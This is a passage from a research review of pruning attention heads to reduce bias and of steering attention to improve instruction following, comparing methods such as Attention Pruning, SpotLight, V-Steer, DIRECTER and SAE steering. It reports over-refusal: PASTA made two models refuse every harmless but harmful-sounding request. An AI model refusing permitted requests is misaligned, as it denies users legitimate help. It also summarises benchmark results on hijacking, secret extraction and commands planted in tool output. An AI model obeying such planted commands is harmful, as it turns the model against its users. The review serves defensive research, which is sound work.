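| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 | −41% / +13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.377 / 9.5 | −21% / +6% |

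Attention Pruning reduced gender bias by up to about 40% and beat an older method, FASP, on both bias and perplexity in four of the six models. In GPT-J the advantage in perplexity was small (13.17 against 13.23), and in GPT-2 the difference in bias was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. FASP achieved lower bias in the small GPT-Neo model, and in Llama 2 it cut bias by about 14% with no increase in perplexity. A developer who mainly wants to preserve Llama 2's abilities might reasonably prefer FASP.

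The comparison is also slightly unfair to FASP. For each model, the team chose the number of heads that gave FASP its lowest bias, regardless of perplexity. Pruning fewer heads would often have reduced bias less but also raised perplexity less, and Attention Pruning may not outperform FASP at all of those settings.

Random pruning did surprisingly well in the smallest models. In GPT-2, it achieved three-quarters of Attention Pruning's reduction in bias, with lower perplexity than FASP. Much of the benefit in that model may therefore come from how many heads are removed rather than which ones. Random pruning also gave the small GPT-Neo the lowest bias score in the table, but the pruned model no longer produced meaningful text. The choice of heads seems to matter more in the larger models, where random pruning achieved only about a fifth of Attention Pruning's reduction in GPT-Neo 1.3B and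 about a quarter in Llama 2.

As a control, Dasu and colleagues removed up to 20% of the heads at random and reported the best result. They did not match the number or the layers of the heads that Attention Pruning removed. In Llama 2, for instance, Attention Pruning could remove at most 51 heads, or 5%. A matched control would be fairer, and could make the chosen heads look either better or worse.

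Removing the heads raises perplexity by 6% to 19%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is the study's only measure of ability, and it is a weak indicator of whether a model still answers questions or follows instructions as well as before. All six models are plain pretrained models from 2023 or earlier, and four have fewer than 2 billion parameters. The study therefore gives almost no evidence about the fine-tuned assistants that most people use, and none about frontier models.

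*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's weights instead of removing heads. It looks for the point where the model's text first becomes toxic and makes the responsible token less likely there. The paper measures bias with the same formula. On five open models, the method reduced bias and toxicity more than fine-tuning did and raised perplexity only slightly.

### Effects on other kinds of bias

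Dasu and colleagues chose which heads to prune based only on their effect on gender bias, then measured bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in the same pruned models. All four fell in all six models. The largest relative reduction, 65%, was for age in GPT-J, where the score fell from an already low 0.069 to 0.024. In Llama 2, bias fell by 16% for race, 14% for nationality, 20% for sexual orientation and 42% for age.

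They did not test religion. Zayed and colleagues had found that, in three small models, heads that contributed to gender bias also tended to contribute to bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation. For religion, the only exception, the correlation was absent or slightly negative, depending on the model. Pruning DistilGPT-2 for gender bias made its religious bias slightly worse.

Bias may have fallen in every category because the same heads contribute to several kinds of bias. In GPT-2, Zayed and colleagues found one head that increased all five kinds of bias they measured. But pruning may also have made the models less toxic in general, which would shrink every gap between groups even if their relative toxicity stayed the same. Dasu and colleagues report bias and perplexity but not average toxicity, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

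All these categories also share one test, with the same style of prompt and toxicity classifier. Tests of this kind agree poorly with one another. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models using HolisticBias and two similar sets of prompts. The correlations between the tests were only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning substantially changed the scores. A set of heads that does well on HolisticBias may therefore do less well on another test of the same bias, and Dasu and colleagues leave this question open.

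### Whether pruning carries over to another context

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fix for bias in one situation works in another. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned assistant. In their main scenario, a user wants to buy something from a named person and asks the model how much to offer. The prompts differ only in the product and the seller's name. Americans strongly associate each of the 64 names with either Black or white people.

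The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and compared the average offers:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar X_{\text{Black}} - \bar X_{\text{white}}}{s_p}$$

The standardized mean difference (SMD) expresses the gap in units of $s_p$, the pooled standard deviation, so that they could combine prices for cars and chairs. They selected the ten products with the largest gaps out of 30. The average SMD for these ten was −0.59, so the model suggested clearly lower offers when the seller had a Black-associated name.

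To choose which heads to prune, the researchers scored each head by the largest attention weight from any later token to any part of the name. They pruned the 40 heads with the highest average scores for Black-associated names, except any that were among the top five for white-associated names. They also tried pruning individual neurons, scoring each by its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. They removed neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated names.

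They then tested three increasingly general repairs, always on the ten purchase prompts:

- A prompt-specific repair removes the components found with one product and tests the model on that same product.
- A within-context repair removes only the components that nine of the products have in common and tests the model on the tenth.
- A cross-context repair removes the components common to nine prompts about other matters, such as the hourly cost of tax preparation or the share of income to save for childcare.

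| Components removed | No pruning | Prompt-specific | Within-context | Cross-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.59 | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| Neurons | −0.59 | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.37 |

Pruning heads removed about 70% of the gap on the prompt used to find them, about half on a new product, and almost nothing when the heads came from other contexts. Pruning neurons worked better in all three cases, but still removed less than 40% of the gap when the neurons came from other contexts. On the prompt used to find the neurons, pruning them overcorrected, making the average offer a little higher for Black-associated names.

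At least 98% of the pruned model's answers were plausible, meaning they were numbers within the range that the unpruned model had produced. This check is much narrower than perplexity, because a model could pass it even if it could no longer do anything except suggest prices.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context, with no single "bias neuron" to remove. A developer therefore can't expect one repair to work for every use. They argue that the law should place some responsibility on companies that deploy a model for a particular purpose, since they know the context and have the data to test the model.

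The results support the practical warning better than the claim about how the model represents bias. Each more general repair removes only the components that appear in every one of several lists, so it removes fewer components. The cross-context repair made the fewest changes to the model, which could partly explain its weak effect. The study had no control that removed an equally small number of components found with the purchase prompts.

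The choice of heads may also explain why the cross-context repair had so little effect. A head that attends to a name may have an ordinary function, such as tracking who the seller is. Ma and colleagues selected heads that attend to names, whereas FASP and Attention Pruning select heads by how removing them changes bias. Nobody has tested whether removing the heads that Attention Pruning finds with toxic text would reduce the gap in price offers, or the reverse. DiffHeads, the method in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025), uses a third criterion.

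Some studies of neurons show more promising transfer. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used three yes-or-no questions about race and problem-solving to find neurons that seem to encode knowledge about bias. Strengthening these neurons, rather than removing them, also made the model less likely to choose answers that fit other racial stereotypes. But transfer between categories can be very uneven. *I CAN Debias* (2026) studied neurons that help a model counteract its own bias. Those found with gender questions affected other categories most, while those found with questions about nationality or sexual orientation had much less effect.

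### Removing part of a head

Neurons did better than heads in Ma and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a whole head may be too large a unit to remove. Jahan (2026) tested this in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* with a method called ROBIN, which keeps a head but deletes the four directions in which its output changes most when the pronouns in a sentence switch between male and female. Nadaf applied the same operation to the residual stream, rather than to single heads, to remove a "persona subspace".

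Jahan changed 20 heads in each of four small models and measured the average difference between the probabilities the model gave "he" and "she" in the same sentence. In GPT-2, zeroing the heads reduced this gap from 15.3 to 10.5 and raised perplexity from 71 to 96. ROBIN, which deletes only the four directions, reduced the gap slightly further, to 9.8, and raised perplexity only to 76. In DistilGPT-2, zeroing reduced the gap from 14.7 to 4.5, compared with 7.0 for ROBIN, but it raised perplexity from 126 to 312, compared with 135 for ROBIN. Jahan measured perplexity on shorter passages than Dasu and colleagues did, so all of these perplexities are higher than theirs.

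The two approaches changed nearly the same heads, so most of the difference in side effects must come from how much of each head they removed. The evidence on bias is weaker, partly because Jahan used the same collection of sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. On StereoSet, where 50% means no preference, GPT-2's preference for stereotyped sentences rose from 60.2% to 62.3% with zeroing and to 61.7% with ROBIN. The gap can also shrink without the model becoming fairer. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.4 and "she" 0.2, halving both probabilities halves the gap but leaves "he" twice as likely as "she".

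Mean ablation is another gentler option. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), applying it to the ten most biased heads lowered a measure of biased choices from 34% to 27%.

It is also hard to predict whether removing individual neurons, rather than whole attention heads, will raise or lower bias. In *Fairness Pruning* (2026), researchers zeroed at most 40 neurons in small Llama models, choosing the neurons whose activity changed most when a prompt mentioned a different group. The models kept over 99% of their general performance on average. But in six of eight experiments on the 1-billion-parameter model, bias moved in opposite directions on ambiguous questions and on questions with a settled answer. As with SAE features, the size of a neuron's reaction doesn't indicate whether it amplifies or suppresses a stereotype.

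## Experiments that steer attention to improve instruction following

Instruction following is easier to score than bias, because a program can check whether an answer contains commas or has at least ten sentences. But the scores that different research groups report for the same unsteered model on the same test differ by about 30 percentage points, so it is hard to say how much attention steering improves instruction following.

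### PASTA's results on two early models

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA in 2023 on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, which had not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They used four tasks and marked a different part of the prompt in each:

- In JSON formatting, the model reads a short biography and gives the person's occupation in JSON, a text format for data. They marked the instruction.
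- In pronoun changing, the model rewrites a biography with "they" in place of "she" and "he". They marked the instruction here too.
- In BiasBios, the model picks a person's occupation from 28 options. They marked the first sentence of the biography, which mentions it.
- In CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, for example that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball. They marked the new fact.

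PASTA steers only heads that did well when steered one at a time on sample tasks. This search takes a lot of compute. Kang and Kim calculate that it would require more than a million runs of Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 examples from one task. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the selected heads work on a task left out of the search. The table gives LLaMA-7B's accuracy in percent.

| Measure | No steering | Three worked examples in the prompt | PASTA, task left out of the search | PASTA, task included |
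|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Correct occupation in the JSON | 54.9 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| BiasBios | 87.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact preferred to old | 58.5 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

Steering attention produced large gains that simpler ways of emphasising text did not. For example, putting asterisks around the instruction lowered the share of valid JSON outputs from 60.0% to 18.6%.

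In the second row, LLaMA-7B steered with heads chosen on the other three tasks wrote valid JSON more often but gave the correct occupation less often than without steering. The same happened in GPT-J even when the search included the task: valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, while correct occupations fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. This is the loss of context that theory predicts for strong steering, since the model followed the marked instruction but made less use of the biography. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they steered more heads, and recommend steering between 50 and 150.

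The pronoun scores may be too high because the task's original scoring could reward an empty response. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) changed the scoring for this reason.

### SpotLight on seven newer models

Venkateswaran and Contractor published SpotLight at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. They tested it on seven open assistant models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and compared it with PASTA applied to 75 attention heads in each model. The table gives two IFEval accuracy scores: the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, then the percentage of individual instructions it followed.

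| Model | Prompts, no steering | Prompts, PASTA | Prompts, SpotLight | Instructions, no steering | Instructions, PASTA | Instructions, SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 53 | 55 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 47 | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 56 | 60 |
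| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 57 | 57 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 67 |

SpotLight improved every model, including the two largest. Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average relative improvement of 26% in prompt-level accuracy across IFEval and ManyIFEval, a harder test with ten instructions per prompt. Accuracy on ManyIFEval rose from about 17% to 23%. On IFEval alone, the average gain was 7.7 points, or 18% in relative terms. PASTA gained less than one point.

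The SpotLight paper also introduces a test of longer conversations, in which the user gives five instructions at the start and then makes five requests. Over the conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. The biggest change was in Granite 3.1 8B, where the decline shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%.

Repeating the instructions at every turn is an alternative to steering. In a separate comparison, repetition cut an unsteered model's decline from about 20% to about 5%, so it may prevent forgetting at least as well as steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight was still more accurate than repetition, and that using both helped further. On a test of refusals, models did better when the instructions came before the user's question, and SpotLight improved the results in either position.

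On ComplexBench, which also penalises a model for failing at the underlying task, SpotLight helped most with instructions about structure, such as templates and punctuation, and somewhat with those about style and topic. It did not help with instructions to be supportive or helpful, perhaps because a model can attend fully to such an instruction and still be unable to carry it out.

The questions in HotpotQA require combining two facts from a longer text, and the researchers marked both facts in each sample. This tests whether a model can use emphasis on evidence as well as on instructions. It is also a best case, because a user who could already identify both facts would seldom need to ask the question.

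### Refusing harmful requests

SpotLight can also strengthen a safety instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any question about them. They applied SpotLight to this list and tested 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, many of them disguised as fiction or research. On average, SpotLight raised the overall refusal rate by 6.2% and the rate of refusals with the exact reply by 9.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals with the exact reply rose by 28.3% and overall refusals by 9.4%, so much of the gain in that model came from using the prescribed sentence rather than refusing more often.

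WildJailbreak also has 210 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention in a speech. With SpotLight, models answered slightly more of these on average, though Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly fewer. PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse all of them, and refusing everything would have looked like a success on a test with only harmful requests.

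SpotLight can fail in the same way if the target is too high. As Venkateswaran and Contractor raised it, the models refused harmful requests more often, but harmless ones too.

### Which heads to steer, and how strongly

In SpotLight's tests, steering a single head or all the heads in a single layer had erratic effects and often lowered accuracy. Steering the same head position in every layer did better than no steering, and steering all heads did best. This is consistent with PASTA's failure when steering all heads, because PASTA steers each head much more strongly.

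The evidence on steering strength conflicts. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that IFEval accuracy stayed fairly stable as they changed the target. Kang and Kim wrote their own version of SpotLight because no official code was public. They found that a target of 0.3 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's prompt-level accuracy from 73.5% to 59.7%, while a target of 0.1 raised it to 76.3%. The two versions may differ in some detail, and the two groups also started from very different baselines.

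### The gap in the IFEval baseline

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B followed 55% of IFEval's instructions in SpotLight's experiments, while Zeng and colleagues report 82.4% for the same model on the standard test. The gap should be larger under the same scoring rules, because SpotLight's experiments used loose scoring, which overlooks small deviations, and Zeng and colleagues used strict scoring. SpotLight raised the model's score to only 62%, about 20 points below Zeng and colleagues' unsteered result.

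The two groups used different prompts. IFEval prompts often mix the task and the instructions in one sentence, which leaves no separate span to steer. Venkateswaran and Contractor therefore had another model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrite each prompt with the task first and the instructions in a list at the end. The rewritten prompts may have been harder to follow.

Kang and Kim's results make this unlikely as a general explanation. They used the same procedure, with GPT-4o-mini doing the rewriting, and ran the unsteered Llama model on both versions. It followed 82.1% of the instructions in the original prompts and 81.5% in the rewritten ones. Separating the instructions therefore lowers the score by only 0.6 points, which leaves over 25 points of the gap unexplained. Mixtral may have rewritten the prompts badly, for instance by dropping requirements that the scoring program still checked. A limit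 on the length of answers or a wrongly formatted chat prompt could also lower scores. None of the papers identifies the cause.

The gap appears in more than one model. Qwen2.5 7B's baseline, the average of its prompt-level and instruction-level scores, is 53% in SpotLight's results and 72.4% in Kang and Kim's. Qwen2.5 3B's baselines are 47.5% and 63.9%, respectively.

A low baseline leaves more room for improvement, and steering may simply have restored some of what a poor set-up had lost. Kang and Kim's trial gives some idea of the gain from a better starting point:

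| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-level | No steering | SpotLight | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkateswaran and Contractor | 55% | 62% | 7 | 16% |
| Kang and Kim, target 0.1 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 2.1 | 11% |

The gain shrinks by more than two-thirds in points, but the two results are much closer when measured as a share of the instructions that the unsteered model failed to follow. This suggests that SpotLight has a real but modest effect on this model. Even the smaller gain may be slightly too high, because Kang and Kim used IFEval itself to choose the target of 0.1.

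The gain did not hold for every model. In Qwen2.5 3B, SpotLight raised the average of the two scores by 10 points in the original experiments but lowered it by 1.1 points in Kang and Kim's. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it made almost no difference. A developer whose model already performs normally on IFEval can therefore expect SpotLight to add a few points at most, and possibly none.

### V-Steer and conflicting instructions

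Models fail much more often when two instructions contradict each other. Developers generally want the system prompt to take priority over the user, and the user over text that a tool returns. V-Steer, the value-scaling method that Zeng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is meant to restore these priorities.

Suppose the system prompt says to answer in English and the user says to answer in French. V-Steer works as follows:

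1. Run the model once on the whole prompt and find its most likely first word, here "Je".
2. For each head *h*, calculate how much each instruction directly adds to the score of that word. For an instruction with tokens *S*, the contribution is

$$\phi_h(S) = \sum_{t \in S} A_{h,t}\; r^\top W_h v_{h,t}$$

Here $A_{h,t}$ is the head's attention weight on token *t*, $v_{h,t}$ is that token's value vector, $W_h$ is the head's output matrix, and *r* is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Je".

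3. Select the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's by some margin.
4. In those heads, multiply the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25.
5. Generate the answer as usual. The model stores the prompt's values for reuse, so a single edit affects every later word.

If the system instruction lowers the score of "Je" by 0.1 in one head and the user instruction raises it by 0.6, together they raise it by 0.5. After the edit, they contribute −0.35 and 0.15, so together they lower it by 0.2. The actual effect on the score also depends on how later layers process the head's output.

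In many current models, several attention heads share one set of values. V-Steer edits the set if any head that uses it meets the condition, so it also changes some heads that don't meet the condition.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on Control Illusion, a benchmark of direct contradictions, such as a system prompt that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who asks for fewer than five. Without steering, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters obeyed the system prompt in 4.3% to 17.8% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. V-Steer raised this to 70.2% to 92.0%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt reached 31.7% at best. Steering attention weights instead, with settings tuned in the same way, reached 58% to 79%.

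These gains are far larger than SpotLight's on IFEval, partly because the tasks are different. In Control Illusion, the model can easily follow either instruction and only has to choose the right one. V-Steer is also given more information, since someone has to mark both instructions and specify which should take priority. The method can favour either instruction. In another test, a single user message attributed one request to a CEO and a contradictory one to an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's request 42.1% of the time in simple prompts, and this fell to 14.9% when Zeng and colleagues used V-Steer to favour the intern's.

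Marking the instructions automatically worked well when another language model did it with one example to follow. A method that tried to find the instructions from attention patterns alone did much worse, with 29% to 58% compliance.

Part of the gain came from the choice of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a randomly chosen half of all heads raised compliance from about 7–11% to 59–69%, compared with 79–86% for the heads that V-Steer selects. A random half will include many of the selected heads, so this does not show that the choice is unimportant. Steering only the heads that V-Steer leaves out had almost no effect, with compliance at 5–16%. Outputs also collapsed into repetition about 14 times as often with all heads steered, and 17 times as often with the random half, as with the selected heads.

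### More realistic conflicts

V-Steer had uneven results on IHEval, a broader benchmark that includes conflicts in longer tasks, instructions hidden in tool output, and attempts to extract secrets from the system prompt. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B when instructions conflict. The "reminder" is a paragraph in the prompt that explains which source of instructions has priority.

| Test | No steering | Reminder only | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder |
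|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules, one turn | 14.5 | 16.0 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Classifying text | 0.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
| Resisting hijacking | 19.2 | 32.3 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Keeping secrets | 11.3 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Ignoring commands planted in tool output | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Average of all nine tests | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

V-Steer works best on formatting rules like those in Control Illusion. It offers little protection against commands planted in tool output, a serious threat to models that browse the web or read email. Zeng and colleagues attribute this weakness to the special formatting that each model uses for tools.

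Averaged over all of IHEval, V-Steer with the reminder slightly outperformed HieraCRO, a method that trains the model to respect the hierarchy, on three of four models. On the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 33.0 against HieraCRO's 41.8. Training also did better on safety, where one set of fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B weights scored 85.5, compared with 39.1 for V-Steer and 54.2 for V-Steer with the reminder.

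### What V-Steer costs when nothing is wrong

Most users do not contradict the system prompt, so a method that runs all the time must not worsen responses to ordinary requests. Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on a version of IHEval in which the user and the system prompt agree. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B fell by only 2.0 points, but its score for resisting hijacking fell from 66.2 to 57.6 and its score for keeping secrets fell from 64.1 to 56.6. The researchers describe the intervention as largely benign in this setting, but these drops in the safety scores are a serious drawback for a tool meant to enforce safety instructions. An operator would need to detect conflicts between the user and the system prompt and switch V-Steer on only then.

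General benchmarks have no conflicting instructions to mark, so Zeng and colleagues ran them with V-Simple, an aggressive variant that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 57.6% and its IFEval score from 82.4% to 80.1%. The MMLU loss is unsurprising because the suppressed user message contains the question.

Milder suppression avoids most of this. When V-Simple reduced the user's values by 25% rather than 75%, MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Compliance on one part of Control Illusion still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%, compared with 82.9% at the default setting.

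Very strong steering can produce misleadingly good safety scores. At extreme settings the model sometimes writes nonsense, so an attempt to make it say a forbidden phrase fails even though the model has not obeyed the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a steering strength by the average score.

### Rejecting steps that would harm the answer

Most of these methods keep the same settings from the first word of an answer to the last. DIRECTER, the token-checking method that Kang and Kim published in March 2026, decides anew at each token. It multiplies the instruction's keys by 100, a very strong push. If $p$ is the unsteered model's probability for each token, *a* is its own first choice and *b* is the steered model's first choice, DIRECTER accepts the steered step only if

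$$p(b) \ge 0.5\, p(a)$$

Suppose the unsteered model gives "and" a probability of 0.5, a full stop 0.3 and a comma 0.1. If steering makes the full stop the most likely token, the step passes because 0.3 is more than half of 0.5. If steering makes the comma most likely, the step fails, and DIRECTER retries with half the layers, keeping those that most influence the model's attention. When the unsteered model's second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, no different token could pass, so DIRECTER skips steering to save time.

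In Llama-3.1-8B, DIRECTER raised IFEval accuracy from 73.5% to 78.8% by prompt and from 81.5% to 84.8% by instruction. It also avoided the loss of context that PASTA showed on JSON. Kang and Kim asked the model to solve school mathematics problems and give the answer as JSON:

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
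| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |

Of the three steering methods, only DIRECTER improved the format without making the mathematics worse, though worked examples did just as well. Adding DIRECTER's check to PASTA and SpotLight improved both methods, which supports the idea that a few badly chosen tokens cause much of the damage.

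As a control, Kang and Kim steered random positions in the prompt instead of the instructions. The average IFEval score still rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when DIRECTER steered the instructions. So about 40% of the improvement did not require steering the instructions, though the exact share is uncertain because the random result varied by about 1.1 points between runs. Kang and Kim interpret this as evidence that marking the wrong span does no harm. It could also mean that some of the gain comes from disturbing the model's first choice whenever a close alternative exists.

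The check also limits what DIRECTER can correct. If the unsteered model gives "Je" a probability of 0.9, no other token can reach the required 0.45, so the answer begins in French regardless of the system prompt. DIRECTER is therefore better suited to a model that is close to following an instruction than to a model that strongly favors a conflicting instruction. Its main tests don't include conflicts between system prompts and user instructions.

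Gains in other models were smaller. The average IFEval score rose by 2 to 3 points in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and by 0.3 points in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

### The cost in speed

Steering attention weights directly can slow a model down considerably. Current systems use software such as FlashAttention, which calculates attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. A method that edits the weights needs that table, so it has to use slower software. SpotLight also has to apply softmax twice, once to measure how much attention the instruction already gets and once after changing the logits.

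Zeng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B took 10.3 milliseconds to generate a token without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer (1.01 times as long) and 24.7 with attention steering (2.40 times as long). V-Steer is fast because it edits the stored values once and leaves the attention calculation unchanged.

Venkateswaran and Contractor report a much smaller slowdown for SpotLight, from 3% to 33% depending on the model and test. They timed the steered and unsteered models without batching or other optimisations, so the unsteered model was probably slower than it would be in practice, which makes the relative slowdown look smaller. Kang and Kim found that DIRECTER produced about 16% less text per second than the unsteered model but more than twice as much as SpotLight.

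SEKA, a method from Li and colleagues, also avoids the problem by changing the keys before the model calculates attention. It strengthens the part of a marked token's key that tends to change when the text becomes relevant to a question. SEKA added about 0.03 seconds per sample, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled memory use.

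## Comparisons with prompting and with other steering methods

Each method's own developers reported most of the gains described so far, and they also chose the tasks and set up and tuned the rival methods. PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's scores by 8 to 41 points in its developers' tests, but when SpotLight's developers ran it on IFEval with newer models, it raised scores by less than one point. The models, tasks and numbers of steered heads all differed, so it is hard to tell from these two results how good PASTA is.

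A trial under one protocol tests every method with the same model, questions, judge and rule for choosing a steering strength. It can also include prompting, which most developers would try first.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several other steering methods. It tested them at two layers in each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept is the published label of an SAE feature, so every concept has a feature that ought to match it.

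The model answers ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, and the steering method has to bring the concept into the answer. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. When the concept is baseball and the instruction asks for a poem, a good poem about the sea scores 0 overall, and so does a string of baseball words that isn't a poem. A fluent poem that mentions baseball only awkwardly gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other scores, so its overall score is 1.5.

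| Method | What it does | Average of all four layers | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices that add to the weights | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
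| DiffMean | Adds the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Adds the matching SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

SAE steering came last of these six methods, behind even DiffMean, which requires only an average and a subtraction. An answer with no zero on any of the three counts scores at least 1, so SAE steering's average of 0.165 means that at most one answer in six was acceptable on all three. With prompting, at least 45% of answers were.

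The averages also imply that prompting scored about 0.71 in the 2B model and 1.07 in the 9B model, while SAE steering scored about 0.16 or 0.17 in both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the larger one was much better at following a prompt and no easier to steer with a feature. The prompting result seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 from a separate run of the same kind of prompt on the 9B model.

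The design disadvantages SAEs more than it appears to. Steering with a feature may not have the effect its label suggests, as several of the bias experiments showed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may have lowered the SAE scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that the instructions were sampled at random, not designed to test each concept.

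The steering test in AxBench also measures only whether a method can add a topic to an answer. Prompting should do well at this, since developers train assistants to follow prompts. The test provides weak evidence about how well a method removes misaligned behaviour or works when the model ignores its instructions.

### Choosing better features

The first reply to AxBench was that it steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov illustrate the problem with two features. One is active on the word "primary", and turning it up made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The other promotes the word "hair", and turning it up to the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

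Their output score picks out features like the one for "hair", which make the model produce the words they promote. Computing it takes one run of the model per feature, on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and no examples of the concept. They then repeated the AxBench test on the 9B model, keeping only features above a threshold:

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
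| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and her co-authors describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's figures. But their rerun without any filter produced much higher scores than AxBench's, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Relative to that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.

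The filtered SAE average also covers only the concepts whose feature passed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. A developer who needs a particular concept may find that the filter removed its feature. In a broader sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen replace the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature from 20 candidates, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all features.

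With these changes, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score at several of the sites. Its concept scores nearly matched those of prompting, but its overall scores did not, so most of the remaining gap must be in fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

The result from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the output score as one of their filters, only partly supports the explanation from Arad and her co-authors, because removing that filter made only a modest difference. Better labels alone seem to be enough to find features that steer well. But like the output score, Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure starts from the features that match best, and doesn't provide a feature for every concept a developer might want.

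Recent work also tries to improve how features are chosen when a method steers with many at once. Such methods usually score every feature by how differently it behaves on good and bad examples, then take the top *k*. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that the top *k* is not the best set. When they kept the top half of that set and drew the other half at random from features ranked somewhat lower, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top *k*.

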